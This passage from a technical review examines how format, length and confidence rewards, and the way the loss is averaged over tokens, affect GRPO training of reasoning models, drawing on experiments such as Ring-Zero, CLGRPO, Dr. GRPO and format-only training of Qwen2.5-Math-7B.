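Many recipes reduce the reward for format errors by much less than the −1 penalty does. The weights in the table's last column come from *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026), a recipe for reasoning about images. In that recipe, the format term itself can lower a response's reward by at most 0.1.

However, a small weight protects correct solutions only if the grader can find them. This recipe's accuracy term checks only the boxed answer, so the two correct responses in the table would earn 0 and the wrong boxed one would earn 0.1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would match those in the penalty column.

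The penalty is still harsher in other groups, even with a strict grader. Suppose one response has a correct boxed answer, another has a wrong boxed answer, and two have no box. Under the −1 rule, the wrong boxed answer has an advantage of +0.30, so training reinforces it even though the group contains a readable correct answer. With the weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its advantage is −0.42.

SimpleRL-Zoo is therefore evidence against severe penalties for models that have not learned the format. It did not test a small bonus, and a simple additive format reward often worked best in *PrAg-PO*'s experiments. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that the wording of a rule can also cause failures.

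### Models that already follow the format

Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Video-ToC*, tested an ordinary format reward on a model that had already learned the format. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and video as well as text, on 1,000 worked examples. They then trained it with GRPO, with and without the format reward, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about videos. The table gives accuracy on three video benchmarks and the share of test responses in the correct format, all as percentages.

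| Training | MMVU | MVBench | VideoMME | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without format reward | 66.1 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 100.0 |
| With format reward | 66.2 | 64.7 | 58.6 | 100.0 |

The differences are at most 0.3 points and go in both directions. This is expected, because a format reward that every response earns cancels out in GRPO's formula. Tan and colleagues also note that their parser may give 0 to a correct answer outside the answer tags, so the run without an explicit format reward still had an implicit one. They dropped the explicit reward as unnecessary.

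They dealt with a similar cancellation in their main reward, which is larger for correct answers to questions that the model often gets wrong without reasoning. All correct answers to the same question get the same reward, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between questions. They restored this difference by multiplying the advantages afterward.

Two other projects based on Qwen2.5-VL support Video-ToC's result. In *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains models to locate people and objects in videos, the training curves were nearly identical with and without a format reward. The researchers attribute this to the model's existing ability to use the required tags. *TPRU* (2026), on understanding sequences of events and procedures, reports slightly worse results without the reward. Because all three projects used the same family of models, they give little guidance for a model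 that has trouble with the tags.

### Models that have to learn the format

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CLGRPO*, trained one such model, InternVL2.5-1B, which has about one billion parameters, to identify which of eight emotions an image expresses. They fine-tuned it on examples with written reasoning, then trained it with GRPO using both format and accuracy rewards. The format reward kept fluctuating and never reached 100%.

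Format therefore competes with accuracy throughout training, and the model has to learn the tags and the task from the same signal. Wang and colleagues argue that this confuses a model with so little capacity.

To address this, they trained on the format reward alone for ten iterations before adding the accuracy reward. The table shows average accuracy and recall, which is the share of images with a given emotion that the model identifies correctly.

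| Training | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 73.36 | 71.15 |
| Fine-tuning, then format only | 73.29 | 71.24 |
| Fine-tuning, then format and accuracy | 75.00 | 73.34 |
| Fine-tuning, then format only, then format and accuracy | 80.31 | 77.53 |

The format stage did not improve the model's answers by itself, since accuracy and recall hardly changed. If the grader had been missing many correct answers because of bad tags, scores should have risen as soon as the tags improved. The benefit appeared only in the next stage, when format interfered less with the accuracy reward.

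A difference of 5.31 points is large for ten iterations of training. The experiment covers only one model and one task, and the researchers did not test whether larger models benefit too. They also fine-tuned a version of the same model on the emotion labels alone, without written reasoning, and it reached an accuracy of 78.68 and a recall of 78.51. Much of the gain that the format stage made possible therefore recovered performance that the model had lost when it learned to write out its reasoning.

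A format reward can also matter when the format does more than separate reasoning from an answer. *Atlas* (2026) trains a model to send parts of a problem to other models and tools. Its format reward enforces the syntax for these calls and the order of reasoning and action. Without the reward, average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 53.3%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 10 points. A malformed tool call can deprive the model of information it needs to solve the problem.

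*ATLAS* (2026), an unrelated paper on visual reasoning, found a smaller effect. Removing the format reward lowered accuracy on the BLINK benchmark from 51.3% to 50.0% and made the final answers harder to parse. The drop may therefore reflect answers the grader could not parse more than weaker reasoning.

Results for models that judge other models' responses are mixed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) started from a fine-tuned judge and compared GRPO with and without a format reward. Without it, agreement with the reference judgments fell from 49.7% to 42.9% on JudgeBench but rose from 60.7% to 63.4% on the RMB benchmark. The judge also became more susceptible to bias. The researchers suggest that, without the format reward, training tended to bypass the written reasoning and reward the final decision more directly.

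### The cost of asking for structured output

These experiments all changed a training reward. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) instead measured the effect of prompting an existing model for structured output. They compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, testing ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing.

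All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average across the three reasoning tasks. When the researchers only requested a format, the average loss ranged from 0.9 points for OLMo 3.1 32B to 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy improved for some combinations of model, task and format, and the loss was most consistent in mathematics.

Grading errors account for little of this loss. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues had another language model judge whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, because ordinary extraction kept missing correct answers inside the markup and made the loss look larger. For the other reasoning tasks, they searched the text for the chosen option when they could not parse the structured output.

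They also separated the effect of the format request from that of constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was 55.7% with it and 57.3% without it, compared with 61.5% for free-form answers.

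One likely cause is that structured responses leave less room for visible reasoning. About 71% of them were shorter than the free-form response to the same question, and answers changed from right to wrong most often when the response became much shorter or much longer. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting it think before producing the structured output improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11.

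Three of the four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or nothing when asked for a format without constrained decoding, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on average. The loss is therefore not inherent in structured output, and training may be able to remove it, although the companies have not disclosed what made their models resistant.

Lee and colleagues' tests make it plausible that a model reasons worse while trying to follow a format it has not mastered, as Llama may have done in SimpleRL-Zoo. The tests involved no training, so they do not show that a format reward lowers accuracy. Reasoning models also usually follow a less demanding format than a JSON document. They reason in ordinary text and need only a pair of tags or a box for the final answer, much like the arrangement that recovered most of the lost accuracy in these tests.

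## Ring-Zero: a format rule that makes the model stop

A format rule that requires only a pair of tags can be too loose. In Ring-Zero, a model rewarded for correct answers and thinking tags kept writing garbled text after the answer. A stricter rule that also specified how a response must end solved the problem. Responses can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to format, and researchers disagree about the cause.

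### The recipe

Ring-Zero, published in July 2026, repeats the R1-Zero experiment on a larger scale. It applies zero RL to two base models from the Ling-2.5 family, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion. Like DeepSeek, it adds accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. Each is 0 or 1, so a response earns 0, 1 or 2. Fixed rules check the answers to the early problems. Such rules can't reliably compare answers to the later problems, so another language model judges whether those answers match the reference.

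After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on trimmed versions of good responses from that stage and ran a second stage, which raised the score to 92.5%. Both stages used the format reward, so these scores don't show how much it contributed. The researchers tested the reward separately on the 104-billion-parameter model because they lacked the resources to run ablations on the larger one.

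### Format A and Format B

The ablation compared two rules. Format A required only thinking tags around the reasoning. Format B required thinking tags, then answer tags, then the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its response.

With Format A, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the responses and found endless garbled text after the answers. The model stopped properly with Format B, which the researchers used in all stages of training.

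The way GRPO assigns advantages may explain the extra text. Once every response has thinking tags, the format point cancels out, and nothing else in Format A depends on how a response ends. Every token in a correct response gets the same positive advantage, including any text after the answer. If 3,500 tokens of garbage follow a 500-token solution, seven-eighths of the tokens that training reinforces are garbage. The researchers did not test this explanation.

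Format B changes two things, so the ablation doesn't show which one mattered. The end-of-sequence rule is the obvious candidate because it directly rewards stopping, but the answer tags may also have helped by marking the answer for the grader and giving the model a clear point to finish. A third run with answer tags but no end-of-sequence rule would have separated the two effects.

It is also unclear how much reward a response loses by running on. The researchers write that "only properly terminated rollouts receive any credit" (a rollout is a sampled response). That describes a gated reward, but their formula is a plain sum, under which a correct answer followed by garbage would still earn 1 for accuracy. The table shows both readings for a group of four responses, assuming the grader can find every answer and the responses differ only in correctness and whether they stop.

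| Response | Reward, plain sum | Advantage | Reward, gated | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stops | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |
| Correct, runs on | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, stops | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, runs on | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

Stopping raises the advantage under both the gate and a plain sum, so the sum could have been enough to end the garbled text. The gate has a bigger drawback, because it makes the model less likely to produce correct solutions that run on and more likely to produce wrong answers that stop. SimpleRL-Zoo's penalty for a missing box had a similar effect.

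The two descriptions may agree in practice. A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer gets 0 under either rule, and the grader might extract an answer only when all the tags are in place.

The Ring-Zero paper describes a side effect called context anxiety, in which the model sometimes abandons its reasoning near the length limit and guesses. The paper attributes this to the zero reward for an unfinished response. In one example, the model had to count the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal. It gave up and settled on 20, although the correct answer is 110. An accuracy reward alone would also encourage such guesses, because a guess is sometimes right, unlike an unfinished response.

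The comparison of the two formats covers reward and length without reporting benchmark accuracy, so it shows that Format B controls length but not that it improves reasoning.

### Two ways to average the loss

Even with proper endings, responses grew longer throughout the first stage. The researchers attribute this mainly to how the loss averages over tokens. GRPO's original objective divides each response's contribution by its length $L_i$, so a long response counts as much as a short one. This is a sample-level loss. A token-level loss instead divides the sum over all tokens by the total number of tokens in the group, so a response with three times as many tokens has three times the influence. The two losses give each token these weights:

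$$w_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{G\,L_i} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{L_1 + \dots + L_G}$$

Ring-Zero compared the two losses on the 104-billion-parameter model. Responses grew much longer with the token-level loss and stayed the same length with the sample-level loss. Ring-Zero therefore used the token-level loss in the first stage, to get the model to reason at length, and the sample-level loss in the second.

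Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that dividing by each response's length, as the sample-level loss does, makes wrong answers longer. The next table shows why, using a group with two correct and two wrong responses. The figures are each token's weight times the advantage, summed over 1,000 tokens and over the whole response.

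| Response | Sample-level, per 1,000 tokens | Sample-level, whole response | Token-level, per 1,000 tokens | Token-level, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.250 | +0.250 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | +0.083 | +0.250 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.083 | −0.250 | −0.125 | −0.375 |

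The sample-level loss penalizes each token of the long wrong answer only a third as much as each token of the short one. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer during training, while correct answers tend to get shorter because the loss reinforces each token of a short correct answer more strongly.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), replaces the response's length with a constant, such as the maximum length. It also removes the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

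When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with only an accuracy reward, responses lengthened under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter. It changes two parts of the GRPO formula, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, although that is the part directly linked to response length.

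The same bias may have affected earlier experiments. Liu and colleagues found that five open implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization divide by response length, although the algorithm's formula does not. One of them is Open-Reasoner-Zero's, so the division may have caused some of the length growth in that project.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also favors the token-level loss to control length. It reports that very long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words, which the sample-level loss penalized too weakly. Switching to the token-level loss made length grow more steadily. The switch raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41% to 42%, but the developers kept it because it made training more stable.

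### Why the accounts disagree

Dr. GRPO and the token-level loss both give every token in a group the same weight. Liu et al. and the Ring-Zero paper therefore describe much the same change, but they disagree about whether it makes responses longer or shorter.

Ring-Zero argues that a token-level loss favors long responses because it gives them more credit. This explanation covers only correct responses. Training also pushes a long wrong response down harder than a short one. In the table, the extra influence of the two long responses cancels out. If both correct responses had 3,000 tokens and both wrong ones 1,000, the upward push would total 0.75 and the downward push 0.25, so longer responses would become more likely. With the lengths reversed, the downward push would be three times the upward one, and responses would get shorter.

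The effect of a token-level loss thus depends on whether the longer responses in a group tend to be right or wrong. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding the steps before a model's first mistake, likewise derives that GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones are longer than the incorrect ones. *EviRover* (2026), on agents that inspect images, adds that a sample-level loss keeps the upward and downward pushes equal regardless of length.

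This could explain much of the disagreement. The longest responses in DAPO's training were often gibberish, and presumably wrong, so a token-level loss would discourage them. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base also tended to be longer than correct ones during GRPO training.

Ring-Zero may have been in the reverse situation. Format B already discouraged run-on text, and a base model just learning to work through a problem may do better when it writes out more steps. The researchers do not report the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately, so this is a guess.

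The effect of dividing by length also depends on the model's accuracy. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), high accuracy tends to shorten responses and low accuracy tends to lengthen them. The paper considers this effect minor in GRPO, where the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance. A minor effect is consistent with the flat length in Ring-Zero's sample-level run, but it would also mean that the length bias explains less of the growth in Liu and colleagues' GRPO run.

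In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the token-level loss consistently produced longer responses than GRPO's sample-level loss, the same direction of effect as in Ring-Zero. The longer responses were not necessarily more accurate. Neither loss reliably shortens responses, so developers who switch between them need to check the result on their model.

*VL Norm* (2025) gives a reason to keep some division by length. It shows that the variance of a response's contribution to the update grows in proportion to its length, so a few long responses can make training noisy. By its analysis, GRPO's original loss is biased, Dr. GRPO's is noisier, and DAPO's has both problems.

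### Longer answers to solved problems

The Ring-Zero paper also reports that responses grew longer on simple questions, meaning those the model answered correctly on its first attempt. The paper calls this length inertia. Similarly, doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses nearly twice as long but raised the reward only slightly.

The Ring-Zero paper explains length inertia as a shortcut in which the model learns that writing more is a safer way to collect reward. But the reward does not increase with length. When all 16 responses to a question are correct and well formatted, every advantage is zero, so neither loss can directly lengthen the answers to that question. The growth has to come from updates on other questions, which change the same parameters.

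Their measurement may also exaggerate the effect. If they selected the simple questions anew at each step, the set would have gained harder questions as the model improved, and those need longer solutions. A correct first attempt doesn't guarantee that the other 15 attempts were correct, so some of these questions may still have produced updates.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) provides cleaner evidence because it followed a fixed set of questions through GRPO training. At the start, every response in the group was already correct for each of these questions. Responses still grew longer, on both training and test questions, and words associated with reasoning became more frequent on easy and hard problems alike. The model seems to have learned to reason at length whether or not a problem required it.

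A format reward like Format B cannot correct this, since a needlessly long response that ends properly still earns the full point. Ring-Zero instead cut repeated checks and circular reasoning from the responses used for fine-tuning before the second stage. In a third stage, it sorted the questions by difficulty and gave each level its own length limit and prompt. In its shortest mode, the resulting model averaged 2,353 tokens per response and scored 68.8% on AIME 2026. In its longest, it averaged 20,817 tokens and scored 91.4%. Other projects reward or penalize length explicitly.

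### Did the larger model need less help?

The researchers say that the 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to learn to structure its reasoning and check its own work, while the trillion-parameter model learned both without one. They see this as an example of the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually outperform human-designed rules.

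The paper gives little evidence for this claim. It mentions the smaller model's extra reward in a single sentence and doesn't give its design, its weight or the results of training without it. For the larger model, it shows selected responses with numbered steps and checks, but it doesn't report how often either model does these things. The researchers also had a language model compare the clarity of the larger model's reasoning with that of four models from other companies. It preferred Ring-Zero's reasoning, but the comparison didn't include the smaller, 104-billion-parameter model.

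The trillion-parameter model also received some guidance, since its reward included a point for Format B and its prompt asked it to reason step by step, which may be why it numbered its steps. Some of the behavior may also have come from pretraining. Liu and colleagues gave R1-Zero's base model 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than the base model, but its responses with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

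There is better evidence that size improved accuracy. The trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 71.7% after 5,200. This comparison doesn't show whether a larger model can do without a format reward, since both models received one.

### Simple format rewards and the 70-character rule

*PrAg-PO* trained small models with many prompt templates at once, and its best results often came from simple additive format rewards. Some templates asked for tags, a separate check of the solution or a particular closing sentence. Each template had its own format reward, worth up to 1 point, which the researchers added to 1 point for a correct boxed answer. For a template with four tags, each tag that appeared exactly once earned 0.25. The researchers didn't check the order of the tags, because the model learned it anyway. Templates with no format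 rule gave every response the full point, which cancels out within the group.

To test the format rewards, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 13 templates with only the accuracy reward. This run was consistently less accurate and collapsed after about 1,500 steps, while the run with format rewards kept improving for more than 2,000. Without the format rewards, the model largely ignored the templates and wrote its reasoning in free form.

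The format rewards seem to have helped by making the model follow varied instructions, which kept its responses diverse. This benefit differs from Format B's, and a recipe with one template may not provide it.

Training on varied templates may also have made the model less sensitive to the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that the same base model averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template, but only 7.9% with R1-Zero's. After reinforcement learning, it reached about 40% with any of three templates, given suitable training questions. Much of the gain with R1-Zero's template therefore came from restoring accuracy that the template had reduced. After training with PrAg-PO, the model scored about the same with each template tested.

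PrAg-PO's 70-character rule, which led to early collapse, had the same purpose as Format B. The published code counts characters only from the last boxed answer onward, so a model can satisfy the rule without stopping, by writing gibberish and then boxing the answer again. A sound response can also fail the rule, for example by adding two sentences that check the result. Format B leaves room for such checks inside the thinking tags and directly rewards stopping. These differences may account for the opposite outcomes, but PrAg-PO gives no figures for the collapse and does not investigate its cause.

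## Training on format and length without correct answers

Most of the experiments so far kept the accuracy reward and changed the other rewards, but format-only training removes the accuracy reward. If a model trained this way improves nearly as much as one rewarded for correct answers, most of the usual gain doesn't depend on knowing which answers are right.

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used format and length rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. A format reward alone produced about nine-tenths of the gain from a correctness reward, and a reward for format and length together did better than the correctness reward. However, the format reward produced much less of the gain in other models, and the combined reward's lead over the correctness reward depends on a small number of test problems.

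### The format check and the length curve

The format reward $R_f$ is 1 if the response contains a box with valid mathematics, and 0 otherwise. SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, checks the contents. For example, 3/2 passes, but an empty box or "x +* 2" fails. This is stricter than checking for tags, but it still accepts wrong answers if they are valid mathematics.

The length reward $R_l$ depends on $x$, the response's length divided by the maximum length:

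$$R_l=\begin{cases}1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0\le x\le p\\[6pt] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & p<x\le 1\end{cases}$$

The parameter $p$ sets the length that earns the most reward, which by default is half the maximum ($p = 0.5$). A response with a valid box receives $R_f+R_l$. Any other response receives the lower of that sum and 0, so it can lose reward for its length but never gain any. The table shows the result for a maximum of 3,072 tokens.

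| Length in tokens | $x$ | Length reward | Total with a valid box | Total without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2,304 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 3,072 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

A response that reaches the length limit without a valid box gets the lowest total reward, which is typical of a model stuck in a loop. The length reward falls gradually, unlike the 70-character rule in *PrAg-PO*, so a response slightly longer than the preferred length loses almost nothing.

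Xin and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler length reward that added the length fraction $x$ to the correctness reward, so longer responses always scored higher. Responses grew quickly, and by step 54 the length limit was cutting off 52.9% of them, which severely reduced accuracy.

Once every response in a group has a valid box, the format point cancels out and length alone determines the advantages. Suppose four responses with valid boxes have lengths of 600, 700, 800 and 900 tokens. Their length rewards run from 0.63 to 0.83, and GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.40, −0.39, +0.50 and +1.28. The longest response has the highest advantage even if its answer is wrong. Later in training, the length reward therefore provides almost all of the training signal.

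### Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Xin and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 17,000 problems from the DeepScaleR collection, with eight responses per problem and a limit of 3,072 tokens. In the comparison run, a response earned 1 if its extracted answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. This implicitly rewarded format too, because an answer had to be extractable to match. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of competition problems.

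| Training reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.7 | 50.8 | 42.2 | 36.6 |
| Correctness | 26.7 | 74.6 | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| Format only | 26.7 | 72.6 | 55.4 | 51.6 |
| Format and length | 33.3 | 76.8 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

Format-only training matched the correctness run for about the first 15 steps, which produced more than 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model then barely improved, even after 100 steps. GRPO's formula predicts this plateau, since a group in which every response has a valid box produces no update.

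Responses became shorter over the first 30 steps in all three runs. The untrained model often wrote one box after another, and this stopped after about 15 steps, so much of the lost text was probably repetition. With the length reward, responses then grew by 14.0% while average accuracy improved by 10.5%. Responses in the other two runs stayed short.

The model trained on format and length also used words such as "wait" and "check" more often, especially on hard problems. Xin and colleagues interpret this as deeper reasoning, but the extra words alone are weak evidence of better reasoning. In one of their examples, the model repeatedly solves the same equation without reaching an answer. Their measure of repeated text stayed low after the first steps, so such loops did not become more common overall.

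The share of the correctness gain that format alone recovers is:

$$\frac{\text{format only}-\text{base}}{\text{correctness}-\text{base}}=\frac{51.6-36.6}{53.0-36.6}\approx 91\%$$

Training on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset instead gives almost the same figure, 92%.

### A much smaller share in other models

The same calculation gives about 59% for OctoThinker, which is based on Meta's Llama, and 44% for Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral AI. For Mathstral, more than half of the gain depended on knowing which answers were correct.

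*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* states in its conference-page abstract that format accounts for most of the performance gains early in training and that the method generalizes across model families. Format-only training helped all three models, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the only one for which format explains nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning. The researchers expect limited gains when the base model is weak.

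One likely reason for the difference is that base models have different faults. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found repetition at the end of about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500, compared with about 40% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A format reward can teach a model to stop looping and give an answer, but it helps much less if the model already does so.

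Format's share of the gain also depends on how the researchers measure accuracy. The results above use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. Xin and colleagues also tested models on MATH-500 by sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the choice of tokens partly random. With sampling, the untrained model's score rose from 50.8% to 61.7%, and format's share of the gain fell from 92% to 68%.

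The sampled results can also be used to separate improvements in formatting from improvements in accuracy among correctly formatted responses. The last column below calculates the latter accuracy by dividing overall accuracy by the share of responses in the correct format, assuming that every correct answer was in that format.

| Training | Correct format (%) | Correct answer (%) | Correct answers among well-formatted responses (%) |
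|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 61.7 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, format only | 96.3 | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| GRPO, correctness | 95.0 | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted responses | 95.0 | 71.3 | 75.1 |

Format-only training mainly increased the number of well-formatted responses, which were only slightly more likely to be correct than well-formatted responses before training. Correctness training improved both formatting and the accuracy of well-formatted responses. This comparison may understate how much format-only training improved accuracy, because the responses whose formatting it fixed were probably to harder problems.

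The model in the last row was trained without GRPO. The researchers sampled responses during training, kept those in the correct format whether or not their answers were right, and fine-tuned the model on them. This worked about as well as the format reward. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from the dataset lowered accuracy to 51.3%, so the benefit seems to come from selecting among the model's own responses.

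### A lead of a few problems

The model trained on format and length averaged 3.8 points more than the model trained on correctness. On the MATH training set, its lead was 3.6 points, and it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for the correctness model. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test, so one more or one fewer correct answer changes the three-test average by 1.1 points and format's 91% share to about 85% or 98%.

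The lead looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentages. The three tests have 613 problems in total. After training on the MATH set, the format-and-length model solved 422 of them and the correctness model solved 420. The format-and-length model was four problems ahead on AIME, level on MATH-500 and two behind on AMC. After training on DeepScaleR, it had a larger lead, with 444 problems solved to the correctness model's 429.

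The AIME score in the abstract also changed between versions. The June 2025 abstract gave 40.0%, from the MATH run, while the conference abstract gives 33.3%, from the DeepScaleR run.

Greedy decoding, which should produce the same output every time, does not remove the uncertainty. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the response may then differ. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) ran models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in two 16-bit number formats on identical hardware, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs.

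Changing the GPU type, GPU count or batch size can have a large effect on AIME scores, even with greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of these settings and found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. The variation may be smaller for Xin and colleagues' models, whose responses are shorter. Xin and colleagues fixed the batch size at 128, which makes their result easier to repeat but doesn't show how typical it is.

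*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports AIME 2024 scores for small reasoning models with margins of roughly 3 to 7 points, equivalent to one or two problems. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also calls single-run accuracy on a 30-problem AIME questionable, and says that even two sets of five runs can give different results.

Xin and colleagues' table shows that scores depend heavily on the evaluation setup. When they retested SimpleRL-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 53.3%, compared with a published 63.4%. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues had trained from the same base model with Dr. GRPO and a correctness reward. It averaged 60.0%, so the format-and-length reward did not beat the best correctness-trained model in the comparison.

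### Other test sets and a run without clipping

The base model's pretraining data may have included older test problems, so Xin and colleagues added three benchmarks that they consider uncontaminated. Each of the four models was either trained on the DeepScaleR problems or given no further training.

| Training reward | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | LiveMathBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.3 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
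| Correctness | 16.7 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| Format only | 16.7 | 16.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Format and length | 23.3 | 23.2 | 10.0 | 18.8 |

Training on format alone recovered 85% of the gain from training on correctness here, close to the earlier figure. The results for adding length are less consistent. The model trained on format and length solved two more problems than the correctness-trained model on AIME 2025 and about 16 more of the 272 in Minerva Math, but it scored lowest of the three trained models on LiveMathBench. Minerva Math dates from 2022, so the base model may have already seen its problems.

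The researchers also tested whether the result depended on the clipping in GRPO's objective, which can favor a model's existing behavior even when the rewards are random. With clipping disabled, the model trained on format and length scored 26.7% on AIME 2024. It solved three more problems than the untrained model, so clipping doesn't explain the whole gain. But it no longer beat the model trained on correctness, which had also scored 26.7% with clipping on. The researchers didn't test the correctness reward with clipping disabled.

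### Does training only activate existing ability?

Xin and colleagues compare the base model to a student who knows the material but has poor exam habits. In their view, reinforcement learning adds no new mathematical knowledge and only helps the model use what it has. Their main evidence is pass@64, given here in percent.

| Training reward | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 92.8 | 94.0 | 63.3 |
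| Format only | 91.6 | 94.0 | 66.7 |
| Format and length | 92.8 | 94.4 | 66.7 |
| Correctness | 90.4 | 94.4 | 73.3 |

The untrained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems within 64 attempts, but only 5 with greedy decoding. None of the trained models solved more than 12 with greedy decoding, so their scores could reflect abilities the untrained model already had.

An experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues supports the same view. Without training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they added one problem and the model's own solution to its prompt. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, slightly above the 74.6% that Xin and colleagues reached with correctness training. The evaluations were separate, but the two groups' baselines differ by only 0.2 points, so the comparison is reasonable.

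These results fit the activation account for this model and this amount of training, but they don't establish it for reinforcement learning in general. On MATH-500 and AMC, the base model already solves more than 90% of problems within 64 attempts, which leaves little room to detect new ability. AIME leaves more room, and there the model from the correctness run solved three more problems than the base model. That difference could be noise, but it could also reflect new ability.

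The 3,072-token limit is a further problem because it leaves a model little space to try several approaches or recover from a mistake. In published results that Xin and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B averages 32.1% with a limit of about 3,000 tokens and 63.3% with about 8,000. A correctness reward can hardly teach long reasoning if the limit cuts it off. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for far longer and with a much higher limit, so this experiment can't show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains came from format.

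The limit may also explain part of the advantage from rewarding length. The length reward steers responses toward 1,536 tokens and penalizes those near the limit, so the model may finish more of its answers. The main comparison has no run that combines this reward with a correctness reward, so it doesn't test whether rewarding length helps when the model also learns which answers are right.

### Format-only training as a control for a confidence reward

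Even if format doesn't explain everything, a new reward should do better than format alone before researchers credit it with improving reasoning. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used format-only training as a control in this way. Their method, RENT, rewards a model for being confident, without using correct answers. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward is:

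$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives token $v$ at position $t$. The reward is the negative of the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so it approaches its maximum of 0 as the model becomes certain of every token.

The RENT paper trained six instruction-tuned models with GRPO, using either the RENT reward or a format reward of 0 or 1. It tested them on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and the science test GPQA. Format-only training raised the score in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, often by a point or less, and RENT scored higher than format-only training in 25 of them.

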